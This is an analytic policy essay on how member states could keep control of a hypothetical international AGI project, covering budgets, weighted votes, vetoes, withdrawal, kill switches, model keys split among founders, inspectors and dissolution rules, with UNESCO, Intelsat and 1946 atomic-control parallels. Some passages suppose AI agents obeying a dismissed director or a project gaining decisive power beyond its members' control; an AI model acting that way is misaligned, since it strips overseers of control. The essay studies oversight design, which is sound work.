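This section considers an organization, set up by several states, that trains and holds the strongest AI in the world. No such body exists. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*), but they did not propose to build AI together.

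Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a design for such a project. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. They would stop training the most advanced models outside the project.

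Under Forethought's plan, the United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and votes, and the other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them. Other countries and investors would hold the rest, though companies would not vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as when to deploy a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Half of the project's computing would be in the United States. Forethought calls the plan a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong, but its numbers are specific enough to work out who could use which tool.

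While member states are building the project, it spends their money and has no better AI than anyone else. It then takes the lead in AI, but other states acting together could still stop it. If its lead becomes decisive, they could no longer stop it.

The table covers whether each of the six tools would work at each stage. No government has used any of them on a body with decisive AI capability, so the entries are inferences from the older cases and from how AI projects work.

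| Tool | What it relies on | While members build the project | When it leads | When its lead is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget cap | The project's need for approved money | Slows it | Slows it only if the cap covers its own earnings | Fails unless the project still obeys the governing body |
| Earmarking | Its need for extra money | Adds work the donor wants | Weak | Fails |
| Shareholder votes | Obedience to the governing body | Work for the majority | Work if members know what to vote on | Work only if the AI follows the governing body |
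| Removing the head | The head's power coming from the office | Works | Works if staff and AI systems accept the successor | Works only if the AI systems accept the successor |
| Withholding dues | Its need for members' money | Strong for the largest payer, weak for others | Weak once it earns enough | Fails |
| Withdrawal | Its need for the member | Strong for a member it cannot replace | Weak without a rival program | Fails |

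Part of the last column follows from the definition of decisive capability. If the project can prevail over everyone else, a member that does not control it cannot force it to do anything. The members as a group may still have a say, depending on whether the staff, the governing body or a single government controls the AI.

### Money

The project would depend heavily on its members' money at first. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if current trends continue. Few investors could pay that without government help.

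But this dependence mostly adds to the power of the largest payer, the United States, which already has a majority of the votes. In Forethought's plan the founders invest in proportion to their shares, so the eight smaller founders would provide an average of a little under 2 percent of the money each. If one of them stopped paying, the others could cover the gap, whereas the project would lose more than half its funding if the United States stopped.

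A budget cap would restrain an AI project less than it restrains a UN agency. Inflation shrinks what a frozen agency budget can buy, but better methods would let an AI project do more with the same money. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that even a limit on the computing power used for training would not pause AI development, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. If the cost of training a model of a given ability halves every year, a frozen budget buys eight times as much after three years. To hold the project at one level of ability, members would have to halve its budget each year.

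Earmarks would also restrict this body less than they restrict WHO, where a donor can limit its money to measles vaccination. A donor could likewise limit a grant to medical research, but a general AI system trained with that money would probably also get better at chemistry, programming and persuasion.

Once the project leads, it can sell its services. Suppose it costs $300 billion a year, all paid by members, and two years later it costs the same but earns $500 billion from customers. A member that stops paying at that point does no damage, and the project may owe that member a dividend. Intelsat, which built the first global system of communications satellites, paid its members returns on their investment, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

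The governing body could still limit what the project spends from its own income. The limit would have to explicitly cover that income, since caps on dues at UN agencies did not stop their voluntary funding from growing. Even a well-written cap would work only as long as the people and systems that move the money follow it.

### Votes and the head's office

Staff carry out a governing body's decisions because it pays them, courts recognize its authority, and most staff think it has the right to decide. Votes and dismissals rely on this obedience, so they could in principle still work on a body with decisive AI capability.

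A project that builds AGI has to decide whose instructions the AI will follow. Forethought regards the project's governing board as the most obvious choice. If the engineers succeed in making the AI obey the board, the board controls everything the AI can do, and the project may become a world government in practice. The members as a group would then control the project more completely than members control any existing organization.

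A member in the minority would be much worse off than it is today. When Western countries lost the UNESCO budget vote by 101 to 11, the defeat cost them a few million dollars, and they could leave. A majority that directed a decisive AI capability could overrule the minority on any subject, including matters unrelated to the project.

With 52 percent of the votes, the United States could decide every ordinary question alone. The other eight founders are protected on major decisions, which need the agreement of six of the nine founders, so any four of the eight could block one.

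A veto works only on decisions the project must put to a vote. Forethought's list of major decisions includes which company develops the AI, what principles it follows, when to deploy a model and when to release one for others to run. It does not include the budget or the training of each new model, though members would need a two-thirds majority to agree on the safety policy that governs development. Four founders could therefore stop a release while the project went on training a stronger model for its own use.

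Members also have to understand what they are voting on. In 1983 the United States and UNESCO could not agree on how fast UNESCO's budget was growing, although both had the documents. Delegates to an AI project would have to judge what a new model could do, largely from tests run by the project's own staff or by other AI systems. If those tests are wrong, members could vote on every question without controlling the project.

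Removing the head worked at the chemical weapons organization, where José Bustani lost his post within two months and the staff kept working under his successor. An AI project's head might be harder to remove. Forethought warns that after building AGI, the chief executive of a private company could outwit, collude with or ignore the board. The danger is smaller at first for an international project, because governments, unlike company shareholders, have police and armies.

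The risk that a dismissed director refuses to leave grows as AI replaces staff. Such a director normally needs hundreds of people to keep following orders. If AI agents do most of the work and still accept the director's instructions, a handful of people may be enough. Waiting for the director's term to end would be legally safer, but a four- or five-year term could outlast the whole period in which the project leads without being decisive.

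### Leaving

Withdrawal is the clearest example of an old tool that works less well on a body with decisive AI capability. A member that leaves stops paying, but it also gives up its vote and its access. The project keeps the trained models, the remaining members' data centers, most of the staff and everything the departing member has already paid for.

Under the bargaining condition described earlier, the other members should give in to a threat to leave if doing so lowers the expected cost of a departure by more than the concession costs them. Suppose a member pays $10 billion a year. While members are still building the project, losing that member would cost the others $10 billion a year, so a concession that lowers the chance of departure from 90 to 10 percent is worth up to $8 billion a year to them. Once the project leads, the same member may receive $40 billion a year in profits and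 services for its $10 billion. If it left, the others would have $30 billion a year more to share, so they would have no financial reason to concede anything.

They would have another reason if the departing member could build a rival, but membership makes that harder. Under Forethought's plan, a founder stops training its own advanced models, so the longer it stays, the fewer engineers with recent experience it is likely to have outside the project. The draft treaty also makes the right to buy the most advanced chips a benefit of membership, and it bars countries that train large models without permission from AI-related trade. A member that left to build a rival would therefore lose its supply of the chips it needed.

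A departing state would also have little time. According to Finke, the fastest construction of an advanced AI data center so far took about four months, and the fastest planned construction of a very large one, using about a gigawatt of power, takes twelve months. The state would then have to train a model while the project kept improving its own. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) concludes that no middle power can match American or Chinese AI on its own, though they can preserve some freedom of choice by acting together. Five members leaving at once with a shared plan would therefore be a much greater threat than one.

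Intelsat is the nearest historical test. In the early 1960s, European governments considered threatening to set up a rival satellite system, found that their technology was not good enough, and negotiated as a bloc instead. The 1964 interim agreement gave the United States 60.1 percent of the votes and made an American company, COMSAT, the system's manager. In return, the United States promised to renegotiate. The final agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped the United States' votes at 40 percent and took the management away from COMSAT.

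So members regained control of a strategically important technology from the country that led it. They could do so partly because everyone had expected the American lead to shrink, which made the promise easy for the United States to give and strengthened the Europeans' position later. Forethought notes that the United States may be less willing to make such a trade if its dominance in AI grows over time. Intelsat's members had to wait nine years for better terms, but after nine years of AI progress a member might have nothing left to bargain with.

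### How quickly members can act

UNESCO required members to give at least a year's notice before leaving, and it did little to reform its management until almost three years after the United States left. Congress took five years to approve the IMF's 2010 reform. Even members that agreed on their aims took four years, from 1969 to 1973, to renegotiate Intelsat.

AI developers can change a lot in that time. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed figures from OpenAI for the evaluation organization METR. The figures cover 13 models released since 2022 and show each model's loss, which is how badly it predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own computer code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast.

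At the newer rate, loss would fall as much during a one-year notice period as it did in seven years before. Over four years, the time between the American notice to UNESCO and M'Bow's departure, it would fall as much as it did in about 28 years at the older rate. The second figure is only an illustration, because the faster rate has lasted less than a year and nobody knows whether it will continue.

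The factor of seven also measures something narrower than how fast an AI project gains power. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) explains that loss leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broader indexes of capability show no matching break in trend. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use longer outputs.

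Part of the jump may also be delayed progress. In a comment on the METR analysis, gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up this kind of training for two years and then applied two years of research at once. If so, the long-run rate lies between the two figures.

Even if AI progress doesn't accelerate, the old procedures are too slow. Finke estimates that the United States leads China by about seven months. If a member gives a year's notice when a rival is seven months behind, the rival will reach the leader's starting level five months before the notice expires. A dispute as long as the one at UNESCO could begin while the project was still buying chips and end after the project had gained decisive capability.

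Treaties can allow faster exits. Finke recommends four months' notice for an agreement to limit AI, so that members could respond in time if an outsider began building a large data center. More than a quarter of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study allowed even shorter notice. But a short notice period gives the other members less time to make concessions. At UNESCO, a four-month notice would have run out before members could vote on a constitutional amendment.

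At UNESCO and the IMF, the notice period caused less delay than the years governments needed to agree on what they wanted or to persuade a legislature. Members have acted fastest when the question was yes or no and a majority was ready, as in Bustani's dismissal. That suggests members of an AI project could replace its head in time but probably could not rewrite its rules.

### Why members might keep the upper hand

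AI runs on machines that are always in some country, and that country's government can cut off the electricity, close the roads or arrest the staff. Other governments control the supply of parts. Forethought notes that AI development in the United States depends on TSMC in Taiwan, which makes advanced chips, and ASML in the Netherlands, which makes the machines that produce them. No one can currently replace either company.

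These dependencies give some small members far more leverage than their votes do. The Dutch government, with perhaps 2 percent of the votes, could do more to stop the project by banning exports of ASML's machines than by using any of the six tools. Forethought also mentions threats to supply China instead, to close markets to American AI products and to forbid citizens to work on American projects. It proposes leaving Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese membership more likely, so Taiwan's government might not have a founder's vote even though the chips come from there.

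Cutting off supplies works slowly, though. Suppose the project has 10 million chips and plans to double that number within a year. After six months without deliveries, it would have 10 million chips instead of about 14 million. The cutoff would delay the next model but leave the current one running. As Forethought acknowledges, this leverage could disappear once the United States has enough chips to develop AGI or can make its own.

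Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make a broader argument in the members' favor in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly but think the pace of social change will depend more on people and organizations than on what the models can do. For example, a model may find a new drug in a day, while the clinical trials still take years. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. On this view, a leading project would need time to turn its lead into power, which would give members time to control it through ordinary institutions.

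They have some evidence for this. AI has advanced fastest on tasks where success is easy to check, and in their first tests of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the papers AI agents produced. In international organizations, new instructions usually took years to change what staff did, which also fits their view.

But slow institutions could hurt the members more than the project, because the governing body is also slow to change. If it needs two years to agree on a new rule while the project's AI improves every month, the delay makes it harder for the members to control the project.

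Some uses of AI also need little cooperation from society. A project can use its models to improve its own research without waiting for customers or regulators. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyberattack could let the attacker take control of an enemy's weapons as well as disable them. A country attacked this way could lose its means of resistance before its institutions had adapted.

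Kapoor and colleagues rely on their expectation that capable models will be widely available. The joint project would also make that less likely, because its founders would agree to stop training such models anywhere else. That agreement is meant to prevent a dangerous race and would probably slow the spread of dangerous systems, but it would also leave fewer rivals close behind. *Against racing to AGI* treats close rivals as the main reason a lead might not become decisive. Forethought adds that a group of governments holding the whole chip supply chain would face fewer outside threats than a single country would.

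None of these arguments shows that members could restrain a project that already had a decisive capability. If a host government can stop the project by cutting the electricity, the project's capability is not decisive in the sense used here. The physical dependencies are reasons to think the project would take a long time to get a decisive capability, or might never get one. Those reasons are weaker if the project can remove the dependencies while it leads. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that a leader could buy up chip materials and sites for power plants before others realized how much they would matter.

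### What the host could gain

The government that controls the data centers can stop the project or take it over. This is the main weakness in the argument that members will stay in control because AI needs land and electricity. Land and electricity give power to the state that has them, and the other members may lose as much from that state's power as from a disobedient secretariat.

In Forethought's plan, half the computing is in the United States and the other half is spread among the other founders, who would each have about 6 percent on average. If the United States seized the data centers on its territory and could run the models there, it would immediately have about eight times as much of the project's computing as the average partner. It could also leave the organization legally and keep the data centers, so withdrawal, a weak tool for most members, would be a very strong one for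 the host.

Forethought proposes kill switches in the data centers and models encrypted in pieces that the founders hold separately, both in case the United States takes full control after creating AGI. Forethought is trying to persuade the United States to join, so it would hardly raise this possibility if it thought it far-fetched, though planning for a seizure is not evidence that one is likely.

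The host's incentive to seize the project would grow over time. While members are still building it, the host would gain little more than unfinished data centers from a seizure and would lose its partners' money and chips. Once the project leads, the host could take much more, but the other members could still respond with export bans or sanctions. If the capability is about to become decisive, the host may expect those responses to come too late.

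Intelsat is somewhat reassuring because the United States kept its promise to renegotiate and gave up its majority. But the United States cared most about early decisions, such as which type of satellite to use, and less about keeping control later. With decisive AI, keeping control would be worth more than anything that came before. Forethought leaves open whether any arrangement could enforce a member's commitments once that member had decisive AI capability.

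If the host did take over, the joint project would in effect become a national one. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that national projects concentrate power and make other states fear for their security and sovereignty. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a world in which one state's decisive advantage replaces today's system of independent states with a hierarchy headed by that state. In that world, the former partners would be subordinate to the host, whose project they had helped to fund.

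Member states would have reason to act before they lost their leverage, perhaps by means much harsher than the six tools. *Against racing to AGI* warns that states afraid of falling behind might turn to sabotage or even missile strikes. A member that expects to lose all its leverage next year is more likely to use it this year, even on weak evidence that the host or the secretariat is misbehaving. Members that act on weak evidence might punish a loyal staff or break up a project that was working well. If they wait for clear evidence, they may no longer be able to act on it.

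## Controls that would have to be in place beforehand

The members of a joint AI project would probably lose much of their leverage once it took the lead, so they would have to secure their control before handing over money, chips and engineers. The founding treaty could list what the project may not do without their consent. Each such rule would give some member or group of members a veto.

### Who must agree and who can block

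Suppose the project has five members with one vote each. Each member decides independently and is 90 percent likely to support a useful proposal and 30 percent likely to support a dangerous one. The last two columns of the table show how often each kind of proposal would pass.

| Rule | Must agree to act | Can block | Useful proposals that pass | Dangerous proposals that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
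| Unanimity | 5 | 1 | 59% | 0.2% |
| Four-fifths | 4 | 2 | 92% | 3% |
| Simple majority | 3 | 3 | 99% | 16% |

Unanimity stops almost every dangerous proposal, but it also stops about 40% of useful ones. All three rules would give less protection in practice, because members would not decide independently. If all five rely on the same faulty safety test, they will probably all approve a dangerous proposal.

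A veto also lets a member demand payment for its consent. Suppose a new training run is worth $10 billion to each of the five members. Under unanimity, one member can refuse until the others pay it, and they would pay up to $40 billion in total rather than lose the run. Under the four-fifths rule, a lone holdout has no leverage because the other four can go ahead. Two holdouts can still block the run, but the others need only one of them, so each has a reason to settle for less before the other does.

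When votes are unequal, a single large member can have a veto even if unanimity isn't required, as the United States does on IMF decisions that need 85 percent of the votes.

### Mandates and money that run out

Most international organizations carry on until their members agree to stop them. Under a four-fifths rule, four of the five members would have to vote to end the AI project. If its mandate instead lapsed every two years unless four members renewed it, any two could end it by refusing to renew. They would not have to prove that the staff had done anything wrong, so the staff would need to keep at least four members content.

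A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), uses the same idea on a smaller scale. It would halt the most advanced AI development rather than set up a joint project. A technical body could make some changes quickly, but they would lapse after a set period unless an Executive Council, initially the United States and China, approved them. Each council member could also veto the body's decisions. This lets the experts act quickly without giving them final authority, but either government could undo their work for reasons unrelated to safety.

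A lapse date is little use if members have already lost control by then. Forethought's draft treaty for a joint project would require members to replace it within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. They might therefore renegotiate their control years after developing AGI, the event most likely to take it away. A renewal vote before each large increase in computing power would be better timed. But renewal could become a formality if members depended on the project's services, and a lapsed mandate would not by itself switch off any computers.

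Members can also release money and chips in stages. Suppose they promise 10 million chips in five equal batches, each delivered only if the project passes a safety review. If it fails the third review, it has only 4 million. Staged release works best early on, because members can't easily recall chips they have already delivered, and better software would let those chips do more each year.

Delay would also cost the members money. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht argues that middle powers have to compete at the frontier if they want real independence in AI. Reed, who interviewed him, reports that he estimates an allied project would cost about $500 billion over four years, plus about $100 billion for every six months of delay. If he is right, one member could add about $100 billion to the bill by holding up a batch for six months. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen.

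### Spreading the atomic plants

In early 1946 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson, with advisers led by David Lilienthal, proposed putting an international Atomic Development Authority in charge of every dangerous step in making them. Under their *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, the Authority would own or lease the world's useful uranium and thorium deposits and run the plants that turned them into bomb material. Any uranium mine run by anyone else would be illegal, so inspectors would not have to work out what its owner intended.

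The advisers did not expect the Authority to be able to defend its plants against the countries that hosted them. They wrote that a United Nations guard could be "little more than a token". They wanted the charter to specify where plants and stockpiles would go, so that if a country seized those on its territory, other countries would have similar ones on theirs. The other countries would also take the seizure as a warning to prepare.

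To slow any attempt to make weapons, the Authority would also keep its stockpiles small and, where practicable, in a form unsuitable for bombs. The advisers estimated that a country diverting the material from one licensed power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons.

Under this design, a host can still seize what it holds, but the distribution is meant to keep that from being decisive. If five countries each have 20 of 100 equal plants, a country that seizes its 20 faces 80 held by others. If one country has 50, it can match all the others combined and needs only one ally to surpass the rest. Forethought's plan would put half of the AI project's computing power in the United States, so it would not meet the 1946 standard.

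The Acheson–Lilienthal plan would not have met that standard at first either. All the large plants were in the United States, and they would have stayed there while the Authority built others abroad. The advisers told American readers that if the plan broke down during this period, the United States would be "in a favorable position". This advantage made the plan easier for Washington to accept, but it gave other governments a reason to fear the transition. The advisers suggested that the charter fix the order of the steps. For example, it could require the Authority to certify that it controlled raw materials before taking on some of its other tasks. They left the timetable to negotiators.

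The plan was never tested. President Truman chose Bernard Baruch to present it to the United Nations, but Baruch changed its terms, and the Soviet Union rejected his version. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* suggests that an international AI monopoly based on the plan would face some of the same obstacles.

### Dividing an AI model

A stolen AI model is ready to use, unlike diverted reactor fuel, and the thief can copy it any number of times. Members could follow the logic of 1946 and give every government a full copy, so that no seizure would leave the others without one. But each government could then use the model without asking the rest, and thieves would have more places to steal it from.

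If Forethought's idea of dividing an encrypted model among the nine founders is technically feasible, six of them would have to cooperate to unlock it. No founder could then run a stolen part alone. But any four could lock out the other five, and six partners could unlock the model without the United States, which Washington might not accept.

Encryption protects a model in storage much better than one in daily use, because the project has to decrypt the model to use it. Whoever controls the data center may be able to copy the model while it runs, unless the hardware prevents this.

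The leaders of all nine founders would also have access to the data centers' kill switches. If any one of them can use a switch alone, the project needs the consent of all nine governments to keep running. This would be a strong protection against a takeover, but it would also let one government shut down services that the others' hospitals and banks might rely on. If several governments have to act together, that danger is smaller, but a host planning a seizure has more time to disable the switches.

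### Intelsat's rule for breaking deadlocks

Intelsat's members took control of the satellite system from the United States in stages. The organization's rules dealt with both domination and deadlock, as Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe in their study for Forethought.

Members invested in the system, and their votes depended on how much they used it. Negotiators first estimated use from international telephone traffic and domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometers. Including the domestic calls raised the American share because of traffic with places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. The interim agreement let the American share fall from its initial 60.1 percent as new members joined, but never below 50.5 percent.

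The partners' main protection was a list of fourteen important decisions that needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent. For some of these, including budgets, contracts and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent if members had not agreed after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together had 8.5 percent, so if those three sided with the United States, the European members could delay these decisions for 60 days but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

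A similar rule would weaken holdouts in the five-member project. If a budget needs four votes for the first 60 days and three after that, two members can force a review, but they cannot demand much for their consent. The rule suits decisions where delay does more harm than a mistake, but it would be dangerous for the release of a powerful model, because a majority that wanted a reckless release would only have to wait two months.

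Intelsat's interim agreement also forced members to revisit who controlled the organization. It required the governing committee to report on the alternatives, which the committee did in December 1968, and it required the United States to convene talks on a permanent agreement. The permanent agreement capped American votes at 40 percent, however much the United States used the system. It also created an assembly in which each country had one vote, alongside two bodies with weighted votes.

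For AI, the cap on votes may matter more than tying votes to use. The country with the most data centers and AI companies would probably use the project's models most, so without a cap its votes could grow along with its power.

### What the AI proposals say about control

MacAskill and Hadshar conclude that weighted votes with supermajorities can work politically, "giving the US primary control while providing meaningful influence to allies". They leave open how to weight the votes and which decisions should need a supermajority. Forethought's 2026 plan fills in many of these details and is much more specific than earlier proposals.

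Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* that a consortium be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. It would work at one highly secure site in a neutral country such as Singapore, with benefits "distributed equitably among signatories". It would stop building more capable models if it could not prove the existing ones safe. But the paper does not specify who would judge the proof, how members would vote or how they could remove the head. A single site is easier to guard against thieves, but anyone who seized it would get everything. The paper also mentions a network of fewer than ten laboratories, which would reduce that danger but be harder to secure.

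One of the three, Miotti, has since taken a stricter position and wants governments to ban superintelligence now (*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, 2026).

In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), Abecassis, Barry and colleagues propose a partnership of countries other than the United States and China. They worry more about slow decisions than about disobedient staff. Members would oversee leaders who had "operational autonomy", an arrangement meant to ensure "accountability without paralysis". They do not give a voting rule, so they avoid choosing between accountability and speed.

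| Proposal | Who decides | Where the AI is | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hausenloy and colleagues | Not specified | One site | Voting, audits, removal of the head, dissolution |
| Abecassis and colleagues | Appointed leaders, under member oversight | A few core facilities | A voting rule |
| Forethought | Members, by share of investment | Half in the United States, half with other founders | Auditors who report to members, dissolution |

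Even the most detailed plan, Forethought's, has a gap in its voting rules. Its summary requires the founders' consent for major decisions, but the draft treaty in its appendix requires only two-thirds of the votes. Companies can buy shares but cannot vote. If they bought all the shares open to new investors (23 percent of the total), and the treaty counted only shares with votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 percent of the votes, and could make every major decision alone. Those decisions include setting the rules the AI must follow, such as any rule against loyalty to a single country.

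### Approving training runs as well as releases

Joint approval works best before training starts, because staff or thieves can misuse a finished model even if it has not been released. Members could cap the computing power the project may use for one model and require a vote to exceed the cap.

Such a limit goes out of date as better methods reduce the computing power needed for a given ability. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower their limit over time. But if lowering it requires four votes out of five, two members that benefit from the old limit can block the change. The treaty could avoid this by lowering the limit automatically each year unless four members vote to keep it.

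Approval also takes time, and a rival outside the project would not have to wait. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends that the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, ten years later than it would otherwise arrive in the scenario. Such an agreement would make it much easier for members to insist on a careful vote. Without one, they would be under pressure to approve at each vote.

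### Inspectors who report to members

Members can't use these vetoes well if all their information about the project comes from its head. UNESCO's director-general, for example, withheld an unflattering staff report from the Executive Board.

Inspectors could instead answer to the governing body, which would appoint them, pay them and receive their reports directly. They would need the right to watch training runs, test models before release and question staff in private. This would prevent the head from hiding a dangerous result or an unapproved run, provided the inspectors understood what they saw.

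The advisers of 1946 wanted the Authority's own researchers to do much of the inspecting of national laboratories, because they thought only people who worked in the field could keep up with it. To supervise the Authority, they suggested a UN body that would work like the US congressional committees that approve budgets and investigate agencies. They left the details to be "worked out with extraordinary care and ingenuity".

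An AI project would face the same problem, since the people who understand a new model best are the ones who built it. Members could send their own engineers to work inside the project for a few years and then return home. But those engineers might pass secrets to their governments, or go easy on a project they hoped to join. Members would still have to act on what inspectors find, which UNESCO's board often failed to do with its auditors' recommendations.

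### Rules for closing the project

If members end the project without agreeing on what happens to its assets, each country will probably keep whatever is on its territory. This could give a host country a reason to end the project. Suppose the project's mandate needs four of five votes to be renewed, and one member hosts half the computers. The host and one ally could block renewal, and the host would keep that half.

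The treaty could give every member a working copy of the latest model, so that no one gains an advantage from the breakup. But that would create five separate AI powers just after the members had fallen out. The treaty could instead require members to delete every copy. They would then lose most of what they had paid for, which would make them reluctant to close a dangerous project, and none could be sure that the others had kept nothing.

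Dissolution rules are more reliable if the partners can carry them out without the host's help. If unlocking the model requires six of the nine founders to combine their parts of a key, any four could destroy their parts and leave the other five unable to open it. Destroying the parts would not work if the host had already copied the model while it was running.
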